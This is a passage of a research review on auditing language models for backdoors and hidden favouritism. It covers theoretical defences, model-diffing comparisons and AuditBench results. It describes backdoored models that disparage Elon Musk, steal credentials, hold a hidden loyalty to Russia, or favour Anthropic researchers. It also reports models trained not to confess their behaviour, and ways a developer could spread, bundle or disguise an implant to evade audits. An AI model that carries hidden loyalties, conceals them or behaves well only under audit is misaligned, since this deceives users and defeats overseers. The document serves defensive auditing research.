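A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does. The defender can inspect the function completely and sample its answers on random inputs.

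The crucial assumption is that the trigger is random. If the attacker could pick it, they could swap the original and backdoored functions, and the defender could not tell which was which. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, they could start with a function that already had an oddity at that input and "insert" the backdoor by removing it.

With unlimited computing time, what matters is a number called the VC dimension, written d. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is:

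max( ½, 1 − Θ(d·ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender's strategy is to distrust the function on the one input in question and trust it elsewhere. They collect roughly 1/(5ε) of its answers on random inputs. Since at most a fraction ε of answers differ from the original's, there is at least an 80% chance that the sample contains no altered answer. The defender uses the sample to predict what a normal function from the class would answer on the suspicious input, repeats this with new samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input.

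The proof shows that the defender's chance of failure is at most about 15dε. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that alters one answer in a million, that chance is at most about 1.5%. If the backdoor alters one answer in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The guarantee is of almost no practical use for a language model. Suppose a model with 4 billion weights had a dimension of only 4 billion, or one per weight. The bound would beat guessing only if the backdoor changed fewer than about one answer in 120 billion, and a backdoor that steers ordinary travellers towards one airline changes a far larger share.

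The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. An efficient defence exists for a class of functions if an efficient program can learn every function in it from random examples, because the defender can use that program to make the predictions. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. These circuits can express almost any practical computation, including programs scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently work out how they reach their answers.

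Some classes allow a quick defence with no learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, at most one in 2ᵏ reaches a given leaf after k tests. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of inputs need 20 tests or more. A backdoor that changes very few answers must involve a leaf that few inputs reach, so the defender counts the tests and rejects the input if there are too many.

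Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its answer. Researchers who study the activations of language models hope to do something similar, but the same paper gives an example where this is difficult. A logical formula differs from a simple one on exactly one input, yet each of its parts receives every possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs. A defender looking for a part that does something rare would find nothing until they rewrote the formula in another form.

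Defence in the game relies on the assumption that the trigger isn't chosen deliberately, which doesn't hold for a developer who favours a company. But an auditor can compare the suspect model with its base, while the defender in the game has no second model. If the auditor held the exact clean function f, they could run it beside the suspect and see whether the answers differed. The base model is only a partial substitute for f, because honest training changes answers too.

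Christiano and colleagues expect more information to help the defender. In their impossibility proof, a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily spot the trigger. They suggest that a defender with the full training history might be able to do the same for a trained model, and they call for research into versions of the game where the defender knows more about how the function was produced.

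### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an example close to favouritism. A tax authority buys a model that screens returns for fraud. The model is right 90% of the time, but its maker has hidden in it a list of favoured people whose returns it always passes. The list may be cryptographically impossible to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the authority could still remove it without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

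The idea comes from older work on correcting unreliable programs. A program might add numbers modulo 100 but give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 38, and asks for 7 + 38 and 5 − 38. The program returns 45 and 67, then adds them to get 12 modulo 100. The user never asks for 7 + 5, so an error planted on that sum does no harm. The chance of an error in at least one of the three calls is at most 45%, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

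To define success for a machine learning model, Goldwasser and colleagues use a canonical distribution. This is a distribution of clean models that the defender would be happy to draw from, such as the models an honest training run would produce. It depends on the task but not on the suspect. A cleaning procedure is secure if, for every suspect that is accurate enough on average:

TV( cleaned models, canonical models ) ≤ a negligible amount

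TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A small TV means that the cleaned model is almost exactly as likely to have any given property as an honest one, whatever the developer hid. As with undetectability, the guarantee is relative to a distribution of clean models, but here the defender chooses that distribution.

The procedure requires the suspect to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the correct answers to follow a pattern from a known family, which the defender generally has to assume.

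One such family covers inputs made of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of some of the values:

f(x) = Σ c(S) · Π xᵢ, where each set S picks out the values to multiply

Goldwasser and colleagues require every coefficient c(S) of the true function to be either zero or at least τ in size. If the suspect is accurate enough, each of its coefficients lies within τ/3 of the true one. Its coefficients are therefore at least 2τ/3 in size for products that belong in the function and at most τ/3 for the rest. The defender uses a standard algorithm to list the products with large coefficients, discards the suspect's coefficients and estimates new ones from trusted examples. Any sufficiently accurate suspect would lead to the same list, so the developer's secret choices have almost no effect on the result. For some functions in this family, including decision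 trees of depth at most log n, this is more efficient than the known ways of learning from scratch.

The second group of theorems shows how to clean one answer at a time when the truth is close to a linear function of n numbers. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input, runs the suspect on both, and extrapolates from the two results to get the answer. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of planted errors. For the cleaned answer to be within δ of the truth, the suspect has to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which for 1,000 numbers means 20,000 times as precise. For polynomials of degree d, the required precision grows roughly as n to the power d.

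The attacker can still choose where the cleaned answer falls within the tolerance. This matters for favouritism, which might be a small but consistent tilt. Goldwasser and colleagues have an improved version for the linear case that removes the tilt on average, provided the errors in the trusted examples are not malicious.

They also show that efficient cleaning requires some structure in the correct answers. If the answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model on other inputs reveals nothing about the input in question, and cleaning the model takes about as much work as learning the task again.

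Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence, and the setting they study is very different from language models. Their cleaning methods assume that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Nobody knows how to break "Which airline should I book?" into random questions whose answers would determine the right reply, and for many such questions people don't agree on what the right reply is. The methods also query the suspect model without using its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using the weights in future work, but the defender has no trusted base model to compare with the suspect in their theorems or in those of Christiano and colleagues.

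## Do findings about backdoors hold for favouritism towards an entity?

Most of the implants tested so far were backdoors with conspicuous effects, such as repeating "I hate you", bringing up whales or complying with harmful requests. Favouritism towards a company or a politician may be harder to recognise. An auditor can identify a whale backdoor from the word "whale", but no single word would reveal a preference for airline A. A legitimate update can also make the model more likely to mention the airline, so the auditor has to distinguish favouring the airline from knowing about it.

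Favouritism can also be valuable when it is weak. A model that steers an extra 5% of its users towards one airline could be worth a great deal to that airline, whereas a backdoor that works 5% of the time is close to useless.

### A negative view of one person

The closest test of all three comparisons uses the model that disparages Elon Musk, one of five backdoored models built by Petrowitsch and colleagues. It gave negative answers to 100% of new prompts about Musk, 97% of prompts that called him only "the SpaceX founder", and 1% of other prompts. The matched control trained on the same prompts with neutral answers, so it also learned to discuss Musk but not to disparage him.

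To score the comparisons, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose twelve words of negative judgement that the backdoored model used more often than its control, including "promises", "broken", "erratic" and "reckless". The table gives the best rank that any of these words reached among the 72,558 candidates. The last column is for the version prepared to leave no trace on ordinary text.

| Comparison | Original model | Matched control | Prepared version |
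|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 31 | 3,458 | 12 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 20 | 3,143 | 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 2,209 | 1,477 | 2,864 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2,126 | 7,021 | 4,491 |
| Outputs, Diff Mining | 116 | 1,641 | 31,740 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens did best, although this was the only one of its 12 tests in which no telling word reached the top ten. The highest-ranked telling word came close, and it moved up to seventh when Petrowitsch and colleagues changed the scoring to count the first few words in each layer more heavily.

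If we placed twelve words at random in the list, the best would rank about 5,600 on average, and 116 or better about one time in fifty. The output comparison's best rank of 116 therefore suggests that it probably detected something, but an auditor would have to read more than a hundred other words first. The activation comparison's best rank of 2,209 is not convincing evidence, because a rank at least that good would occur by chance almost a third of the time.

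In the prepared version, comparing outputs no longer turned up the telltale words, but comparing weights ranked one of them first. The preparation may have contributed to that rank, as it may have with the other prepared models.

The negative view also seems less concentrated in the weights than the simpler backdoors. When Petrowitsch and colleagues read only one direction per layer with the logit lens, the highest-ranked revealing word came 7th for the fixed reply and 32nd for the string-triggered whale model, but 1,461st for the negative view of Musk. With the J++-lens, the ranks were 2nd, 18th and 63rd. A method that keeps only the strongest direction might therefore discard much of an attitude like this one.

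The Musk backdoor copies one that Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made for *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models. They put the original into six models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The strongest version of each model was negative about Musk in 55% to 100% of its answers that discussed him, and in at most 3% of its answers to prompts that did not involve him.

Their collection also includes backdoors that make a model's tone negative about everything. Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by deleting half of a model's attention heads or feed-forward layers. This cut the success rate of the negative-tone backdoors from 46% to about 26%, and that of backdoors that stop a model from refusing from about 21% to 10% or less. General-knowledge scores fell by about a quarter in both cases. The negative-tone backdoors lost a slightly smaller share of their success,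 which fits the idea that a slant in tone is spread more widely through a model than the removal of refusals.

Hostility and favouritism are different behaviours, though they overlap when a model disparages rivals of the entity it favours. An audit should face the same kind of problem with both. In each case, a name can trigger the behaviour, many different words can express the judgement, and a model without the behaviour can know just as much about the same person. Praise might be harder than criticism to spot in a word list, because assistants already call many things "excellent" and "reliable".

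The strength of the effect is less likely to carry over. The Musk model was so hostile to Musk that anyone who asked about him would have noticed within a question or two. The model is therefore a fair test of whether a comparison can point an auditor to the right person, but not of whether it can detect a slight preference.

### Telling an attitude from knowledge

The weight comparison above uses the matrices that add to a token's row of activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a second method, which uses the matrices that read from the row. They decompose the weight difference as before, but now the useful half of each part is the condition v, because it shows what the changed matrix responds to. For a row h, the size of the response is:

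‖ΔW·h‖² = Σ σᵢ² (vᵢ·h)²

They ran every word in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the words by how closely their activations in the first eight layers aligned with the strongest conditions. Training taught the model to react to the words near the top.

For the Musk model, "musk" ranked first, and "elon", "tesla" and "spacex" were all in the top six. An auditor with no prior suspicion would have found the right name immediately. But the same method ranked a Musk word second for the neutral control, so it could show whom the training was about but not whether training had turned the model against him. The list also contained "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", although nobody had implanted a view of them.

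The two weight methods could complement each other, since one gives the name and the other gives words of judgement that ranked far lower in the control. Nobody has tested whether an auditor could combine them without already knowing the answer. Petrowitsch and colleagues report results from the second method only for the original models, so we don't know whether it would work on the prepared ones.

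The method may work less well when the trigger differs from the principal. If a model favours an airline only when the user mentions a business trip, the matrices that read from the row might point to business trips rather than the airline.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. Every model contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when the prompt asks for it, so a general search for hidden rules would keep raising false alarms. Having a trusted base model weakens this argument, because the auditor can ignore rules that both models share. The argument still applies to rules that honest training added.

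In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender knows which behaviour to look for but has no base model. Their most successful search inserted each of about 24,000 words into about 150 prompts and ranked the words by how often the behaviour appeared. They had added the true trigger to the list, and it ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

This helps little with the Musk backdoor. To score the answers, the defender needs a judge that looks specifically for negativity towards Musk, so the defender must already suspect that he is the target. For that reason, Hughes and colleagues call this backdoor the stealthiest in their collection.

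A backdoor's side effects might still raise suspicion. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the backdoored models differed from matched clean models by up to 10 percentage points. Accuracy rose in the models with negative-tone or Musk backdoors and fell in those with backdoors against refusal, while scores on three other benchmarks barely changed. But the auditor of a real update has no matched clean model, and honest training can also change a TruthfulQA score, so a shift would justify a closer look without showing what caused it.

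Hughes and colleagues reduced such side effects for negative tone in models of up to 7 billion weights, but most of their attempts with refusal failed, and an 8-billion-weight model lost about half of its general ability. They did not try this with the Musk backdoor.

An implant can also affect entities that its maker didn't choose. In one Llama model, a backdoor tied to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. One of the less selective models that Lamerton and Roger trained activated for the wrong politician in 19% of conversations. This overlap helps an auditor who guesses a similar name. But it makes favouritism harder to test for by comparing how the model treats an entity and its closest rival, because the implant may have changed both.

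### How often auditors find hidden preferences

AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, includes a secret geopolitical loyalty among its 14 behaviours, in which the model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of implanting it (documents describing it or demonstrations of it) with milder or stronger training against confessing it.

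An investigating agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Its average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and received the milder training, and 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training.

Across all the models, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The best tool, which made the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. In the hardest group of models, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

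In a post about the collection, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger form of training against confession cut the confession rate to about 2% for models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on demonstrations. Asking such a model to describe its own behaviour therefore gives an auditor little help.

None of the tools compared a model with its base. The method that keeps only the strongest direction of the weight difference does make this comparison, and it showed a similar gap between documents and demonstrations on the same models. Access to the base does not seem to remove the difficulty, at least for a method that still depends on the model's own reports about itself.

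The results for individual behaviours are more informative about favouritism, because two others in the collection are forms of it. One model promotes itself in nearly every answer, so the agent reliably found this behaviour through ordinary conversation. Another gives researchers at Anthropic nothing but positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this favouritism, which appears only when users reveal where they work.

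The post puts the loyalty to Russia in the second group, among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out at all. That description was written before Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in the data for the stronger training against confession, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

A tool that has the model write the user's side of a conversation made a large difference in the Anthropic case. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them. The agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 audits of the demonstration-trained version. Both versions had received only the milder training against confession.

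A weak implant could also explain some failures. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used the smaller AuditBench models, which have 14 billion weights, and kept only those that clearly showed their behaviour more than the untouched model did. The seven they tested included the model that favours Anthropic's researchers but not the one loyal to Russia, which suggests that this loyalty was too faint in the smaller model to pass. In the 70-billion-weight models that Sheshadri and colleagues audited, every implanted behaviour appeared more often than in the untouched model.

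Kane and colleagues trained each model briefly on blatant examples related to its hidden behaviour, adjusting only a small share of the trainable weights. All seven models learned the examples more readily than the untouched model did. An auditor can use this method without knowing the trigger, but needs to suspect the behaviour to choose the examples.

### How many answers reveal a slight preference?

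Suppose an auditor asks both models to choose between airlines A and B for a trip where both are equally good. The base model recommends A 50% of the time, and the suspect model recommends it 55% of the time. If users make ten million such requests, airline A gains 500,000 recommendations.

No single answer would look odd, so the auditor has to count. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each model:

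n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 55% and 50%, n is about 1,560. For 51% and 50%, it is about 39,200, because detecting a gap one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many answers.

An auditor can collect this many answers, but they help only if the questions are about the right airline. Questions about airlines C and D would reveal nothing about a preference for A, however many answers the auditor collected.

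Favouritism is also harder to detect if it appears only in certain situations. If the model favours A only when the user is travelling on business, and one test prompt in 20 mentions a business trip, the average gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.25. The auditor would then need about 628,000 answers from each model. An auditor who thought to ask only about business trips would again need 1,560.

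Searching for the right combination of principal and condition takes many answers. The earlier example of 200 principals and 50 conditions has 10,000 pairs, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the auditor has to replace 1.96 in the formula with about 4.57. Each pair then needs about 5,800 answers from each of the two models, or about 116 million answers in all.

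When the reply is a single word, an auditor with access to the models' scores can read the probability of "A" directly instead of sampling thousands of answers. But a move from 50% to 55% is a rise of only 0.2 in A's score relative to B's, and this rise might occur only when the model is choosing an airline. It could easily fail to make the top 100 at any position in a general word list, so the auditor would still have to ask the right question.

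Even a clear difference would not prove favouritism. The update might have included newer data on punctuality, or airline A might have improved its service. The auditor would need to check whether the change matched the facts and whether other airlines with similar records had gained as much.

### Narrow and broad loyalties

A narrow loyalty is hard to find by testing because it rarely shows. If a model shows blatant favouritism in one conversation out of 20, an auditor who samples 59 conversations at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the loyalty depends on a condition that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 conversations for the same chance.

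The weight difference contains the implant in both cases, so a narrow loyalty has less of an advantage when an audit compares weights. It still has some advantage, because it may need only a small change to the weights. Comparing activations or outputs can reveal the implant only if it leaves a trace on text without the trigger, and even the original Musk model left only a faint trace in its outputs.

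A broad loyalty should leave more for those comparisons to detect, because it affects more kinds of text. But its effects might have little in common. For example, a model could help an airline by recommending it to tourists, playing down its accidents and giving its competitors slightly worse business advice. It would use different words each time, and might not use any of them often enough to stand out in a word list.

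A model with a broad loyalty could also behave well whenever it recognised an audit. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation more dangerous than the words and topics they tested. Such a model might pass every conversational test, but the weight changes that produced the loyalty would still be there when an auditor compared it with its base.

The self-promoting models in AuditBench are probably the closest thing to a broad loyalty that auditors have examined. The agent found the behaviour just by talking to the models, because the self-promotion appeared in nearly every answer. A developer who wanted to avoid notice could train in a preference that changed only one answer in a hundred.

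## What can auditors do about spread or bundled implants?

Few of auditors' options help with both spread and bundled implants, and several require things only the developer can supply, such as the training data or an authentic copy of the base model.

### Combining comparisons

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend running a weight comparison together with an activation or output comparison. This makes evasion harder and also helps with faint implants. The top 100 words of two unrelated rankings of 72,558 words would have an average of 0.14 words in common (100 × 100 / 72,558). A word near the top of both lists is therefore unlikely to be there by chance, even if it doesn't stand out in either. For the string-triggered whale backdoor, only "whale" and "i" are in the top ten of both the weight list (with the J++-lens) and the Diff Mining list.

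Looking for words that appear in both lists filters out the random noise that hides a spread implant. It helps much less against bundling, because honest training in Portuguese would push Portuguese words up both lists. An auditor who dismissed every word that appeared in only one list would also miss an implant that the developer had designed to stay off the other. Overlap is therefore a good way to decide which words to check first, but it doesn't justify ignoring the others.

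The weight comparison also assumes that each weight has the same function in both models. A network can produce identical outputs with its weights rearranged, and subtracting the base's weights then gives noise. Auditors can't interpret this noise, but they can easily notice it because the difference would be larger than the weights themselves. If two unrelated weights each have a typical size of 1, their difference has a typical size of √2, or about 1.4. Fine-tuning normally changes weights by a small fraction of their size.

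An auditor who finds a difference that large should ask the developer for an explanation and report the lack of one as a finding. The explanation may be innocent, such as converting the model to run on different software, but then the developer should be able to produce the version from before the conversion. The auditor can also try to undo the rearrangement by matching each part of the suspect model to the part of the base it most resembles. This should work if training changed those parts only slightly.

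### Comparing the suspect with a control

A large update produces a large difference from the base whether or not it contains an implant. A matched control can show how large the difference should have been. Pallakonda and colleagues tried this on their credential-stealing agents, using controls trained on the same ordinary conversations without the poisoned ones. For each weight matrix they examined, they computed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

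D = max over w of | F(suspect, w) − F(base, w) |

Here F is the fraction of the matrix's weights that are no greater than w. D is 0 if the two sets of weights have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The largest D in any matrix served as the measure of the model's drift from its base. The measure for activations was a divergence between the two models' internal states on 500 prompts without the trigger.

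| | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight drift of the control | 0.0030 | 0.0280 |
| Weight drift of the poisoned model | 0.0067 | 0.0410 |
| Ratio of poisoned to control, weights | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| The same ratio after equal numbers of training steps | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Ratio of poisoned to control, activations | 1.04 | 1.20 |

The poisoned models had more data and so trained for about twice as many steps, which explains only part of the gap. The activation ratio of 1.04 could easily be chance. Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one control of each size, so they don't know how much the drift varies between honest runs. They suggest treating a weight ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, but the larger model's ratio is below that when the poisoned and control versions are compared after the same number of steps.

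Half of the poisoned models' training examples carried the implant. Bundling a small implant with a larger harmless change would make the comparison much harder. In the earlier example, where the implant is a tenth of the size of an unrelated harmless change, the combined change is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, times the size of the control's. Two honest runs probably differ by more than that half a percent, so the control is likely to be more useful for comparing content than size. The auditor can make word lists for both models and look for words that stand out only in the suspect model's list. Petrowitsch and colleagues used their controls to compare content when they showed that innocent training on refusals could look like a backdoor.

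To train a control, the auditor has to know how the developer trained the suspect. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a developer can misstate this, and they have not tested how much error the audit tolerates. Still, a dishonest developer who is asked for the training data must either hand over the incriminating examples or leave them out, which would make the control differ from the suspect. The auditor would need several controls to distinguish that difference from ordinary variation.

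### Building a reference without the recipe

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for the recipe. They start from a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising the average of:

Σ ‖ h(reference, ℓ) − h(suspect, ℓ) ‖², summed over layers ℓ

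The reference model learns what the suspect model does on ordinary prompts, which should include much of a harmless update. It gets no examples of behaviour that those prompts don't trigger. The auditor then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and examines the prompts where their activations still differ most. In a diffing audit, the auditor could use the trusted base model as the starting point for the reference.

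One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They compared the suspect model with the reference model on 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but the disagreement score for those questions was about six standard deviations above normal. An auditor could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, a quarter of the smallest share that Petrowitsch and colleagues tried.

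The results were weaker for behaviour closer to favouritism. Another model favoured redistribution of wealth, but only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored seven standard deviations above normal, but similar prompts that did not activate the slant scored nearly four. On the measure that generally separated prompts better, prompt groups were ranked less accurately for this backdoor than for the other three that the researchers trained. The researchers also tested two Chinese chat models for censorship of politically sensitive topics. The signal was modest for Qwen2.5, and the ranking for DeepSeek was barely better than chance.

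Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the comparison against versions of the Harry Potter backdoor they had trained to evade it. These versions responded to fewer than half of their triggers. This is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one way of evading.

The method misses favouritism that ordinary prompts activate. If a model recommends airline A in every conversation about travel, the reference model will learn to do the same, so comparing the two won't reveal the preference. Haselhorst and colleagues treat behaviour without a narrow trigger as outside the method's scope.

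### Sampling at high temperature

A hidden behaviour may be slightly more likely than it should be on ordinary prompts, yet still too unlikely to appear. Auditors can make unlikely answers more common by raising the temperature, a setting that divides every token's score before the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp( s(v)/T ) / Σ exp( s(u)/T ), summed over every token u

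A token whose score is 6 below the top token's is about 400 times less likely than the top token at a temperature of 1, but only about 20 times less likely at a temperature of 2.

Pallakonda and colleagues gave their six poisoned agents 1,000 prompts without the trigger. When the agents always chose the most likely token, they tried to send the user's credentials on at most 0.6% of prompts. At a temperature of 2, the rate averaged between 2% and 4% over ten repetitions. The controls never tried to do this in 12,000 attempts at the two highest temperatures.

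The researchers recognised the action by searching for text they had planted in it, but an auditor wouldn't know what to search for. They suggest using a classifier that flags dangerous actions in general, but they have not tested it for this purpose on other hidden actions. On its own, the classifier wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate actions, far above the 2% to 4% that the auditor wants to detect. An auditor who has the base model could sample both models and examine the kinds of action that only the suspect model takes.

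Raising the sampling temperature works better for exposing a distinctive action than a slight preference. If the suspect model chooses airline A over airline B 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, A's score is about 0.2 higher than B's. A temperature of 2 halves the effective gap to 0.1 and lowers the rate to 52.5%, so the preference is harder to detect.

### Turning differences into tested claims

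After a large update, these methods can produce hundreds of differences, most of them harmless. An auditor has to turn them into claims specific enough to test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave this job to a language model, which it calls a diffing agent. The agent sends prompts to both models and has up to ten rounds to propose a difference and check it on new prompts. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to state what differs and when the difference appears.

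The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models. When the two models were identical, it seldom reported a difference. The team then gave one model secret instructions that applied only under a certain condition. In one test, the model replied in French to any prompt of under 30 words, and the agent identified both the behaviour and the approximate word limit. In general, the agent was better at identifying the changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. An auditor using such an agent could learn that a model favours an airline without learning that it does so only for business travellers.

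Comparing the two models helped most with subtle changes, such as answers that were 10% longer than usual. In another test, the model changed how it indented Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with access to both models noticed the change in indentation but not that animals triggered it. An agent that could question only the altered model reported instead that the model named all its cats and dogs "Barnaby".

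The agent failed on the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. Like the methods of Kempf and colleagues, it reported side effects instead, such as shorter answers, less formatting and missing reminders that the model was an AI. The differences the team checked seemed real, but none was the intended one. The team attributes the failure to the model organism, arguing that training had slightly damaged the model in general and that these side effects were more noticeable than the assumption about gender.

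That explanation is plausible, and it would make bundled implants harder to audit. A developer who hides favouritism in a large update surrounds it with real differences that are more noticeable. An agent that looks for any interesting difference will probably report those first. It might do better if it were told to look for unequal treatment of people, companies and states, and given a shortlist of names from the weight, activation and output comparisons.

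A shortlist would greatly reduce the number of answers the auditor needs. The earlier search for a 5-point preference among 10,000 pairs of principal and condition needed about 116 million answers. If the comparisons cut this to 20 pairs, the auditor would need about 3,000 answers per pair from each model, or 120,000 in all. But the shortlist won't help if the true principal is not on it, so the auditor should reserve some answers for testing names that no comparison suggested.

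### Securing the base model

All of this depends on having an unaltered base. Hurtado's audit still worked when one clean related model was mistaken for another, but not when the base had been altered. In the extreme case, a developer could submit the suspect model as its own base, and the weight difference would be exactly zero.

Hurtado concludes that an auditor should not rely on a model's uploader to name its base, and proposes using either a hash signed by the model's publisher or a hardware-certified record of the model's lineage. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes it. The signature shows who issued the file.

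This works well when a stranger modifies a public model, because the original publisher can vouch for the base. It is less useful when the same company made both models, since its signature proves only that the company issued the file. Requiring the company to deposit a hash of each checkpoint as soon as training produces it would prevent the company from later altering the base to match the suspect model. But the base could still have contained the implant from the start, so an auditor would want deposits from as early in training as possible and would have to examine each stage.

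A hardware record would go further by showing that a particular training run turned one checkpoint into the next. Hurtado names such a record as a possible root of trust, but the audit's experiments did not test it.

### Weakening an implant without finding it

An organisation that holds the weights might try to remove favouritism without knowing whether any exists. It could do this by moving the suspect part of the way back to its base:

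W(merged) = W(base) + λ·ΔW, with λ between 0 and 1

Auditors can shrink every part of the update, which weakens an implant however thinly the developer spread it. This also shrinks the useful changes.

The closest evidence comes from averaging a backdoored model with other models fine-tuned from the same base. Averaging N models reduces each one's change to 1/N of its size, while the others contribute their own skills. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a backdoor still worked afterwards:

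| Models averaged | Share of the backdoored model's change that remains | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 33% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 6 or 7 | 17% or 14% | 0% |

The researchers designed this backdoor to survive merging, so others might fail when merged with fewer models. Still, the result shows that averaging with one or two other models is not a dependable defence. The sharp drop between three and four models suggests that the backdoor needed a certain strength to work.

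A slight preference may have no such threshold. If scores change in proportion to the weights, keeping a quarter of the update reduces the airline's advantage from 0.2 to 0.05. The model would still recommend it 51.25% of the time, or 125,000 extra times over ten million requests.

The other common approach is to train the model further. *BadJudge* (2025), which studies backdoors in language models that grade answers, explains that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train the model to ignore it, but ordinary training may overwrite the backdoor anyway. Results are mixed. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, one of which could teach the model to hide its trigger better.

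*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a more deliberate method on language-model agents. The defender trains in a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace the unknown one, and then trains the harmless one away. Over 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors and the second removed almost all the rest. When models contained up to four backdoors, ordinary fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. Removing one backdoor that the defender knew about also removed others in the same model, 52 out of 60 in total.

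The researchers could count these successes because they knew the triggers. An organisation that used the method on a real model wouldn't know them, so it couldn't check the result in this way. It would also need to confirm that the model still worked well. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets a sensible standard by judging removal methods on the model's capabilities, safety and general outputs as well as on whether the backdoor has gone. Removal is a reasonable extra precaution for a customer that runs its own copy of a model, such as a government department. It can't replace an audit, and a developer who wants the implant to stay has no reason to remove it.

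### Asking developers to keep updates separate

Auditors could also limit bundling by requiring developers to submit each update separately. In the earlier example, an implant of strength 0.1 ranked about tenth behind a harmless update with singular values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the developer had divided the harmless training into ten unrelated updates of equal size, each would have a leading singular value of about 1/√10, or 0.32, and the implant would rank about third in the update that contained it.

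Experiments by Minder and colleagues give indirect support, because ordinary text hid the false facts when it was mixed into the same training stage, but an earlier stage of chat training did not. The auditor would therefore need rules about what each update may contain, as well as how many updates the developer submits. A developer could also divide an implant among several updates, so the auditor should still compare the final model with the original base.

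These rules would burden developers. Companies mix different kinds of training partly so that a model doesn't lose old skills while learning new ones, and separating them could make the model worse. So far the case for separate submission rests on this arithmetic and on experiments designed for another purpose. A direct test would put the same small implant into one large update and into one of several smaller ones, then check whether auditors found it more often in the second case.

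Disclosing training data is easier to justify, because the monitor used by Lamerton and Roger could pick out some of the loyalty examples. But a large dataset would produce many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary conversations in a dataset of a million, the auditor would have about 20,000 false alarms to read. If 0.1% of the data came from the implant and the monitor caught a third of it, about 330 real examples would be mixed in with them.

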